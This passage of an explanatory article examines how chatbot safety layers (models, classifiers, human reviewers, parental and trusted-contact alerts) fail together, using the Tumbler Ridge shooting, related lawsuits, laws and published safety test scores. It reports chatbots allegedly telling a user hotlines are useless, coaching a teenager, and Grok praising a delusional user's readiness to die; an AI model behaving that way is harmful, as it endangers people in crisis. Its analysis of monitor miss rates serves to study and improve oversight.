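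$$0.2 + 0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.28$$

This is worse than the software alone. Even a perfect reviewer would leave 20 percent undetected, because those conversations never reach a reviewer. Later steps can fail too. If the sister sees the message and reaches the woman in time in 70 percent of cases, the arrangement works in about half of the dangerous conversations (0.72 × 0.7). If also only one user in ten has a trusted contact, it works in about 5 percent.

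Human reviewers are still useful because they filter out false alarms. Suppose 1,000 of a million conversations are dangerous, and the software flags 800 of them along with 1 percent of the safe ones, or 9,990. If every flag went straight to a relative, 93 percent of the messages would be false alarms. Reviewers who confirmed 90 percent of the real cases and wrongly confirmed 5 percent of the others would send 720 justified messages and about 500 mistaken ones. They would prevent about 9,500 mistaken messages to families but miss 80 of the dangerous conversations the software had flagged.

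A false alarm can harm someone in distress. A teenager who confided in a chatbot because home is frightening may face an angry parent, and an adult who agreed to the feature months earlier may still feel betrayed by an unexpected message. Either may then stop confiding in anyone. HLTH's *OpenAI Introduces Parental Controls With Mental Health Notifications* (2025) reports that OpenAI accepted that some parental alerts would be false alarms but preferred to err toward alerting. That preference makes sense if most parents respond kindly, but a classifier cannot determine whether they will.

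Reviewers could catch some of the software's misses if they also read conversations it had passed as safe. Random sampling would be slow. In the example, about 200 of the roughly 989,000 unflagged conversations are dangerous, so someone who read 10,000 at random would expect to find two. Reviewers would do better to pick conversations by a different signal, such as a sudden rise in late-night use.

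Either approach reduces users' privacy. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* describes a proposed class action by two users who allege that outside companies read millions of conversations without users' consent. People who think strangers are reading their chats may write less openly, which would leave every layer of protection with less evidence.

### Tumbler Ridge: a threat that people did see

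On February 10, 2026, 18-year-old Jesse Van Rootselaar killed her mother and half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. She then killed six people at the local secondary school, and herself. OpenAI's software had flagged her ChatGPT account eight months earlier, and people at the company had looked at it, but nobody told the police. OpenAI agrees that a detector raised an alarm in this case, whereas it is unclear whether any did in the cases of Alice Carrier and Mathias Habib.

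The main facts up to that point are undisputed. CityNews' *Family of 12-year-old Tumbler Ridge shooting victim files civil claim against OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI flagged the account in 2025 for misuse in "furtherance of violent activities" and banned it. The company considered telling the police but decided that the activity didn't meet its threshold of "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others".

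Bond (2026), in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*, describes a dispute over what the reviewers concluded and who made the final decision. The victims' lawyers allege that OpenAI's investigations team found a credible threat of gun violence against real people and recommended alerting the Royal Canadian Mounted Police, but that the global affairs team, which handles public relations, overruled it. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that the head of global affairs had been involved, and denied that public relations played any part. Kwon said the investigators and the legal department report to him.

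According to AFP's *OpenAI facing ‘waves’ of lawsuits over mass shooting* (2026), the lawyers also allege that OpenAI kept quiet "because reporting one case would mean reporting thousands". If there were thousands of similar accounts, nearly all of those users presumably never attacked anyone, and the police would have received many false alarms, like the relatives in the example above. That would be a reason to set the reporting threshold carefully, but not obviously a reason for the threshold OpenAI used.

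The earlier a detector flags someone planning violence, the less likely the case is to meet a threshold that requires the violence to be imminent. Staff could have applied the rule correctly in June 2025 and still not warned the police about an attack the following February. In April 2026, OpenAI described its criteria as flexible enough to cover users who never discuss the target, means and timing of an attack, but it still requires an imminent and credible risk before it notifies the police.

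Van Rootselaar also got around the ban by opening a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after the shooting. The lawyers allege that the company tells banned users how to return, including by signing up with another email address. Either way, the ban meant OpenAI could no longer monitor the account it knew to be worrying, and no alarm about the second one seems to have reached a person. The later months therefore look more like an ordinary failure of detection.

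British Columbia and the local school district have also sued. Tom's Hardware's *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman for 'aiding and abetting'* reports that the province, like Adam Raine's family, objects to OpenAI's Model Spec instruction to assume users' best intentions. The province adds that OpenAI's privacy policy already allowed the company to share personal data with authorities to protect the public. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has apologized for not alerting the police. Engadget's *OpenAI faces lawsuit from British Columbia over Tumbler Ridge shooting* notes that the company has also promised to report credible threats.

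### OpenAI's answer in November 2026

OpenAI asked a federal judge in California on November 18 to dismiss all 41 lawsuits over the shooting. Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026), which draws partly on the Canadian outlet The Logic, reports the company's main arguments: that the First Amendment protects conversations with chatbots, that ChatGPT is an online service and not a product, and that OpenAI had no duty to warn the police.

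The last argument concerns California psychotherapists' duty, in some cases, to protect people whom a patient threatens. Field (2026), in *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*, reports OpenAI's reply that courts should not hold it to that standard. That reply may well succeed legally, but the comparison is still apt in one respect. The victims' lawyers say that trained people read the conversations and believed the threat, and a therapist's duty also depends on what the therapist learns about a patient.

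But this kind of duty could backfire. If a company is liable only for threats its reviewers have seen, it has a reason to let them see fewer.

OpenAI also told the court that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, and that use fell from about 30 messages a day between January and October 2025 to about three a day from November. The absence of any mention of the school helps explain why nobody foresaw this particular attack, but it is a weaker reason for staying silent, because OpenAI's current criteria don't require a user to name a target. The drop in use is a reason for caution about simple signals, since an alarm based on time spent with ChatGPT would have become less likely to go off as the attack approached.

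The province and the school district put the full record at more than 29,000 messages. The two counts may cover different things. For example, only one may include ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI wants the full record to stay sealed, citing the police investigation, while the province and the district propose to black out only the sensitive parts.

The court may never reach these questions. In September, OpenAI argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and many of the records are (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*). The province answered that the most important evidence, the chat logs and OpenAI's internal review records, is in the United States (Capriel, 2026, *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*). The judge has scheduled a hearing on where the cases belong for December 17. The review records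 matter most for understanding the safeguards, because they should show what the reviewers recommended and who decided.

### Protections that need no detector

Some protections don't depend on software understanding the conversation. Parents with linked accounts can set quiet hours, during which the teenager can't use ChatGPT. Overnight quiet hours would have prevented a conversation like Mathias Habib's at 2:10 a.m., however philosophical it sounded. But quiet hours are off unless a parent sets them, and they also block a reply that might have directed a frightened teenager to a crisis line.

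Character.AI, whose users talk to invented characters, launched a feature called Parental Insights in March 2025. It sends a parent a weekly email with the teenager's average daily time on the service, the characters they talk to most, and the time spent with each. The teenager has to add the parent's address, so the feature is as optional as OpenAI's alerts. The email goes out whether or not a classifier has flagged any messages. But it may arrive six days late, and a parent can't tell from it whether a teenager who spends three hours a night on the service is playing out a fantasy adventure or expressing despair.

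Later in 2025, Character.AI barred users under 18 from open-ended chats. To enforce an age limit, a company has to determine a user's age but doesn't have to judge whether the user is in danger. Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026) reports Oregon's allegation that, until August 2026, anyone over 13 could join ChatGPT without confirming a parent's permission, and that younger children could open accounts without verifying their age. Software that estimates age is also a detector and will misjudge some users, though not necessarily those whose distress is hard to recognize.

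The simplest protection of this kind is a permanent on-screen link to a crisis line. Oregon's lawsuit cites a test by Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute in which ChatGPT for Teens offered no resources for 25 percent of more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. The link would have been there every time. Most people would learn to ignore it, but even a weak layer helps if it doesn't fail with the others. In the earlier three-layer example, 512 dangerous conversations in 10,000 got past every layer. If one in five of those users followed the link, the number without help would fall to about 410, whereas adding a reviewer who waits for a flag would leave it at 512.

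### What the law requires

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is one of the first laws written for chatbots that people may treat as companions. Companies may not offer such a chatbot without a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm. The protocol must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service, and the company must publish the protocol's details. If the company knows a user is a minor, the chatbot must also remind them at least every three hours that it isn't human and that they should take a break.

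The reminder depends on the clock and the user's age, but the referral depends on recognizing what the user means. SB 243 doesn't specify how many safeguards a company needs or require that they fail on different conversations, so a company could comply with one classifier that triggers every safeguard. New York's law on AI companions also requires a protocol for detecting suicidal thoughts and referring users to help, but it doesn't address independence. The European Union's AI Act comes a little closer by mentioning technical redundancy, such as backup plans, as a way to make high-risk systems robust, but it doesn't require the backups to be independent.

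Appendix R, the nuclear rule adopted after Browns Ferry, gave plant operators a distance in feet, which an inspector could measure. A chatbot rule can't set a distance, but it could require a company to take the conversations one layer missed and report how many the next layer also missed. From July 2027, SB 243 will instead require companies to report how many crisis referrals they made in the previous year. That number will fall if a company's detector gets worse, but also if its users are doing better.

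### Sagan's case against more layers

Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford University, argued in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding backups can make a system less safe, because a new layer can introduce a cause of failure that defeats the others. He pointed out that each guard added at a nuclear site is also one more insider who might help a thief. Sagan was writing after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when posting more guards at these sites seemed an obvious improvement.

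Parental alerts could weaken a chatbot's other safeguards. If teenagers come to believe that ChatGPT reports them to their parents, some will hide their distress or move to a service without safeguards. The model, the classifier and the reviewers would then lose the same evidence at once. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published anything that shows how often this happens.

Sagan's second concern is shirking, where people take less care because they expect someone else to act. A reviewer may close a doubtful case more readily if the model has already given a hotline number, and a sister named as a trusted contact may assume that a company with trained staff would call an ambulance if things were serious. OpenAI tells contacts that the feature is not an emergency service and that they aren't responsible for keeping the user safe. This is humane, but it leaves a moment when nobody is responsible.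 The concern about shirking applies only to layers that involve people, not to software.

He also warned that managers who believe they have a strong backup may become overconfident and take enough extra risk to cancel its benefit. A chatbot company might release a warmer, more intimate model because alerts are in place, or a parent might stop asking questions after linking the accounts.

The evidence for extra layers is good where a layer can act without waiting for another, as with the chatbot Ash and the improvised pump at Browns Ferry. There seems to be no comparable evidence for alerts to relatives. OpenAI cites expert guidance that social connection protects against suicide. That is a sound reason to involve a relative, but it is little evidence that a text message from a chatbot company has the same effect as the relative's presence.

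Sagan's argument is therefore strongest against the layers that look most independent, because those layers rely on people. OpenAI may still have good reason to keep them, since a visit from her sister may help the woman whose message the software does flag more than any reply ChatGPT could write. The company can guard against shirking by making one named reviewer responsible for each case until someone has reached the user. To check for overconfidence, it could compare how its models handle the same crisis conversations before and after it introduces an alert, with the alert switched off both times.

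## Published test scores: what they say about safeguards failing together

Most test scores that chatbot companies publish cover one layer, the model. They give the share of test conversations about suicide and self-harm in which the model replied acceptably. The scores have risen a great deal since 2025, but they provide little evidence of what the other layers do when the model replies unacceptably.

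### OpenAI's scores of October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that about 0.15 percent of users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. About 0.05 percent of messages contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. ChatGPT now has more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the 0.15 percent share hasn't changed, about 1.5 million people have such conversations each week.

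OpenAI had just updated GPT-5, then ChatGPT's default model, and it measured the effect on self-harm conversations in four ways:

| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Software graded replies in more than 1,000 difficult conversations | 91% complied with OpenAI's rules, up from 77% before the update |
| Clinicians rated 630 replies in difficult conversations | 52% fewer undesired replies than GPT-4o |
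| Difficult long conversations | Over 95% reliability |
| Live use of ChatGPT | An estimated 65% fewer replies that broke the rules in some way |

The model did better in long conversations than in the general set. This may be because the long test, according to OpenAI's caption, used conversations in which someone asks for self-harm instructions. A model could pass that test and still tell a lonely user that hotlines are no use, as ChatGPT allegedly told Alice Carrier.

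OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published the same day, scores two kinds of self-harm content separately. The share of acceptable replies rose from 87.4 to 93.3 percent for self-harm intent and from 80.5 to 89.0 percent for self-harm instructions. The 77 and 91 percent figures must come from a different test or grading method, because no average of 87.4 and 80.5 could be as low as 77.

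OpenAI built these test sets around cases that its existing models handled badly, and warns that the error rates don't represent ordinary use. Selecting cases this way also slightly exaggerates the new model's improvement. A chatbot's replies vary from one attempt to the next, so almost any other model will do better on some of the conversations in which the old model happened to fail. The estimate from live use doesn't have this problem, but it presumably covers only the conversations that OpenAI's software flagged as risky.

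### Anthropic's scores and the trouble with single prompts

Anthropic's published results for its Claude 4.5 models are more revealing because they cover both single messages and longer exchanges. In the hardest test, the model had to continue a real conversation that an older Claude model had started and sometimes handled badly.

| Model | Single messages with clear risk | Multi-turn conversations | Taking over a real conversation |
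|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 97.2% | 56% | 36% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 98.7% | 78% | 73% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.6% | 86% | 91% |

Adam Raine's family alleges that OpenAI tested GPT-4o mostly with single prompts, and that this gave a false picture of its safety. Anthropic's results are for another company's models, but they show how this could happen. Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 scored almost equally well on single messages, but Opus 4.1 failed three times as often as Opus 4.5 in multi-turn conversations. Someone who saw only the single-message scores would have missed most of that difference. The length of the conversations may not fully explain it, since the multi-turn test also checked whether Claude asked clarifying questions and offered resources without being overbearing.

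Anthropic ran these tests without its system prompt to see the model's own tendencies. On its website, a classifier also scans for signs of suicidal thoughts and shows a banner with links to human help. The classifier flags fiction about suicide too, so framing a conversation as a story doesn't automatically avoid the banner. Anthropic doesn't give the classifier's miss rate.

### The system cards of 2026

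A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a new model. By late 2025, OpenAI's harder tests had moved well beyond single prompts. In the card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI describes them as typically very long conversations "seeded with undesired behavior from past models".

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that OpenAI ran its main content tests "on the model without system-level safeguards" and that its tests of deliberate attacks cover only one layer of protection. OpenAI made an exception for difficult conversations about self-harm and violence in which usually no single message reveals the danger. It ran these both with and without "safety context", which seems to be the safety summaries of May 2026, and reported significant gains for Astra on every set.

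In September 2026 OpenAI also released MentalHealthBench, a public test developed with more than 80 psychologists and psychiatrists. Diario TI's *OpenAI pone a prueba las respuestas de la IA sobre salud mental* describes its 1,215 synthetic conversations, of which 28.3 percent are emergencies and just over half aren't acute. Two specialists independently wrote the grading criteria for each conversation, and a third reviewed them. OpenAI's own GPT-5.6 Sol graded the responses. The models still had trouble asking for the right context and judging urgency. Two cards from October, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) and *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), include this test and one with simulated adversarial users.

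Anthropic has tested one pair of layers together. In July 2026, it reported that the safety instructions in its website's system prompt improved Claude Opus 5's handling of harmful requests, in both single messages and longer conversations. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, describes that model's mental health results as comparable to Opus 5's.

When a company tests a model with its system prompt or with safety summaries, the remaining failures are ones that neither the model nor the added layer prevented. These tests give evidence of how the two layers fail together, but they leave out classifiers, reviewers and alerts.

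Comparing scores from different cards is risky. *Section 8*, a summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model responded appropriately in 94 percent of multi-turn self-harm tests, compared with 64 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. The older Opus 4.5 had scored 86 percent in Anthropic's earlier post. Opus 4.6 may have been worse than Opus 4.5, but a stricter test seems a more likely explanation, because the summary mentions updated graders that check for crisis referrals.

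### Outside tests, then and now

An early independent test appeared in the journal *Psychiatric Services* on August 26, 2025, the day the Raines sued. Ryan McBain and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, a research institute, worked with clinicians to write 30 questions about suicide at several levels of risk, then put them to ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. O'Brien and Ortutay (2025), in *Parents suing OpenAI and Sam Altman allege ChatGPT coached their 16-year-old*, report that all three regularly refused the six most dangerous questions. But ChatGPT consistently answered some less direct questions that McBain considered red flags, and Claude answered some of them too. Gemini often withheld even basic statistics, a kind of false alarm. The researchers asked only single questions and didn't rate the quality of the answers.

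Current models do much better on the obvious cases. In August 2026 Transluce, a nonprofit that studies AI behavior, published more than 50,000 simulated conversations between 77 model variants and 157 invented users in crisis. In these conversations, recent models almost never endorsed or facilitated suicide. The remaining problems mostly arose when a model treated the user's situation as a practical task, such as a piece of creative writing or a farewell note. Transluce's chief scientist, Sarah Schwettmann, says in Axios' *Study* (2026) that models "aren't great at detecting" distress behind such requests.

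The models also still differ a lot. IBTimes UK's *Grok Told Delusional User Suicide Was 'Readiness'* covers an April 2026 study in which an invented user with growing delusions talked to five models for 116 turns. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Instant recognized the crisis, while Grok 4.1 Fast praised the user's readiness to die.

Transluce's most useful result about layered safeguards is its comparison of the bare models with the consumer apps built on them, made with special access from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Apart from showing banners with crisis resources, the apps were not generally safer. A banner triggered by a classifier, as on Anthropic's website, adds a phone number to the screen but does not remove a harmful reply.

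Crisis banners can fail too. *What AI chatbots get wrong in a crisis* (Moen, 2026), a page on an app maker's website, cites a study in which a consumer health chatbot showed its crisis banner in only 4 of 14 cases involving suicidal thoughts. Whether users in the other ten cases would have been left without help depends on what the chatbot wrote in its replies.

The main tests cover these layers:

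| Test | Layers tested | Length |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, graded conversations, October 2025 | Model | Mixed, with a separate long set |
| Anthropic, Claude 4.5 | Model, without its system prompt | Single messages and conversations |
| OpenAI, GPT-6 Astra | Model, and in some tests model plus safety context | Conversations |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 5 | Model, with and without the website's system prompt | Single messages and conversations |
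| RAND | The chatbots' answers | Single questions |
| Transluce | Model, and for some developers the whole app | Conversations of about 20 messages on average |

None of them scores a classifier alone.

### The missing number

The figure that would help most is the classifier's miss rate in the conversations where the model itself gave a harmful answer:

$$P(\text{classifier misses} \mid \text{model gives a harmful answer})$$

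An overall miss rate is a poor substitute. Suppose, with invented figures, that a company tests both layers on 10,000 dangerous conversations:

| What the model did | Conversations | Missed by the classifier | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered acceptably | 9,800 | 380 | 3.9% |
| Gave a harmful answer | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| All conversations | 10,000 | 500 | 5% |

The company could truthfully report that its model is safe 98 percent of the time and that its classifier catches 95 percent of dangerous conversations. But there are 120 joint failures, while multiplying the two failure rates would give only 10.

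The classifier's overall miss rate of 5 percent puts no limit on its miss rate in the conversations where the model fails. The classifier misses 500 conversations and the model fails in 200, so the classifier could have missed all 200 of those or none. Both extremes are possible whenever the model fails less often than the classifier. As models improve, the overall miss rate therefore becomes less informative about the few conversations where the user most needs the classifier.

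The audit of the chatbot Ash found that the model failed in 3 of the 80 cases that had got past the classifier. To calculate how often the classifier missed the model's failures, you would also need to know how often the model failed in the flagged conversations, which nobody reviewed. If it never failed in those, the classifier missed all three of the model's failures, or 100 percent. If it failed in 12 of them, the classifier missed 3 of 15, or 20 percent.

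### Why it is hard to measure

Dangerous conversations are rare, so companies look for them with detectors. But if a company measures its classifier only on the conversations that the classifier found, the measured miss rate will be zero. It has to find the dangerous conversations the classifier missed by independent means, such as a different kind of detector or a random sample.

Experts also disagree about which replies are harmful. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with each other 71 to 77 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected from coin tosses. Such disagreement can hide a correlation. In the invented example, suppose the graders correctly identify all 200 harmful answers but also mark 2 percent of the acceptable ones as harmful. That adds 196 conversations, of which the classifier missed about 8. The measured miss rate is now 128 out of 396, or 32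 percent, although the true rate is still 60 percent. Using a language model as the grader could make this problem worse if it misses the same harmful replies as the classifier, because those conversations would not be counted.

The records are private as well. An outside tester can see a banner or a blocked reply, but not a classifier's score or a flag waiting in a reviewer's queue. Transluce published its transcripts with the judges' verdicts, which allows a partial workaround. Anyone could run a publicly available classifier on the conversations in which a model behaved badly and count how many it misses. This would cost little, but it wouldn't show how ChatGPT's or Claude's own classifiers perform, and the users in the transcripts are invented.

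Error rates on difficult test sets exaggerate how often a model fails in ordinary use, and the classifier may also do worse on these sets than on the model's everyday failures. But difficult test sets provide plenty of failures to examine, which a random sample doesn't.

### How many failures a company would need

If a company examines $n$ of its model's failures and the classifier missed a share $p$ of them, the margin of error at 95 percent confidence is roughly

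$$E = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The margin is widest when $p$ is one half. To get within ten percentage points in that case, the company needs

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times 0.25}{0.10^2} \approx 96$$

So about 100 model failures are enough if they come from different conversations, since ten bad replies to one user count for much less than one bad reply to each of ten users. Getting within five points would take about 384 failures.

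Even fewer model failures are enough to find out whether the layers are far from independent. If the classifier missed 6 of just 10, a true miss rate of 5 percent would be very hard to believe, because it would produce such a result only about three times in a million.

How much material a company has to go through to collect 96 failures depends on where it looks:

| Source | Share in which the model fails | Number needed for 96 failures |
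|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's multi-turn tests, Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% | About 690 conversations |
| OpenAI's difficult conversations, updated GPT-5 | 9% | About 1,070 conversations |
| Anthropic's single messages, Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.4% | About 6,900 messages |
| Random ChatGPT messages, if the model fails on 2% of the dangerous ones (an invented rate) | 0.001% | About 9.6 million messages |

In October 2025, OpenAI had nearly enough failures to test whether its safeguards fail together, without anyone having to read 9.6 million messages. On a test set of more than 1,000 conversations, the new version of GPT-5 gave about 90 replies that broke the company's rules, and the previous version gave about 230. Some of these replies may only have left out a referral, so clinicians would have to pick out the harmful ones. The company would then only need to run its classifier on those.

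No developer or regulator seems to publish a joint failure rate for a model and its classifiers. OpenAI's overview of its safeguards lists system cards, a website of safety evaluations and reports on enforcement, but no such figure. California's planned count of crisis referrals can't substitute for this rate. If each detection led to one referral, the classifier in the invented example would produce 9,500 referrals whether it missed 120 of the model's harmful answers or none.
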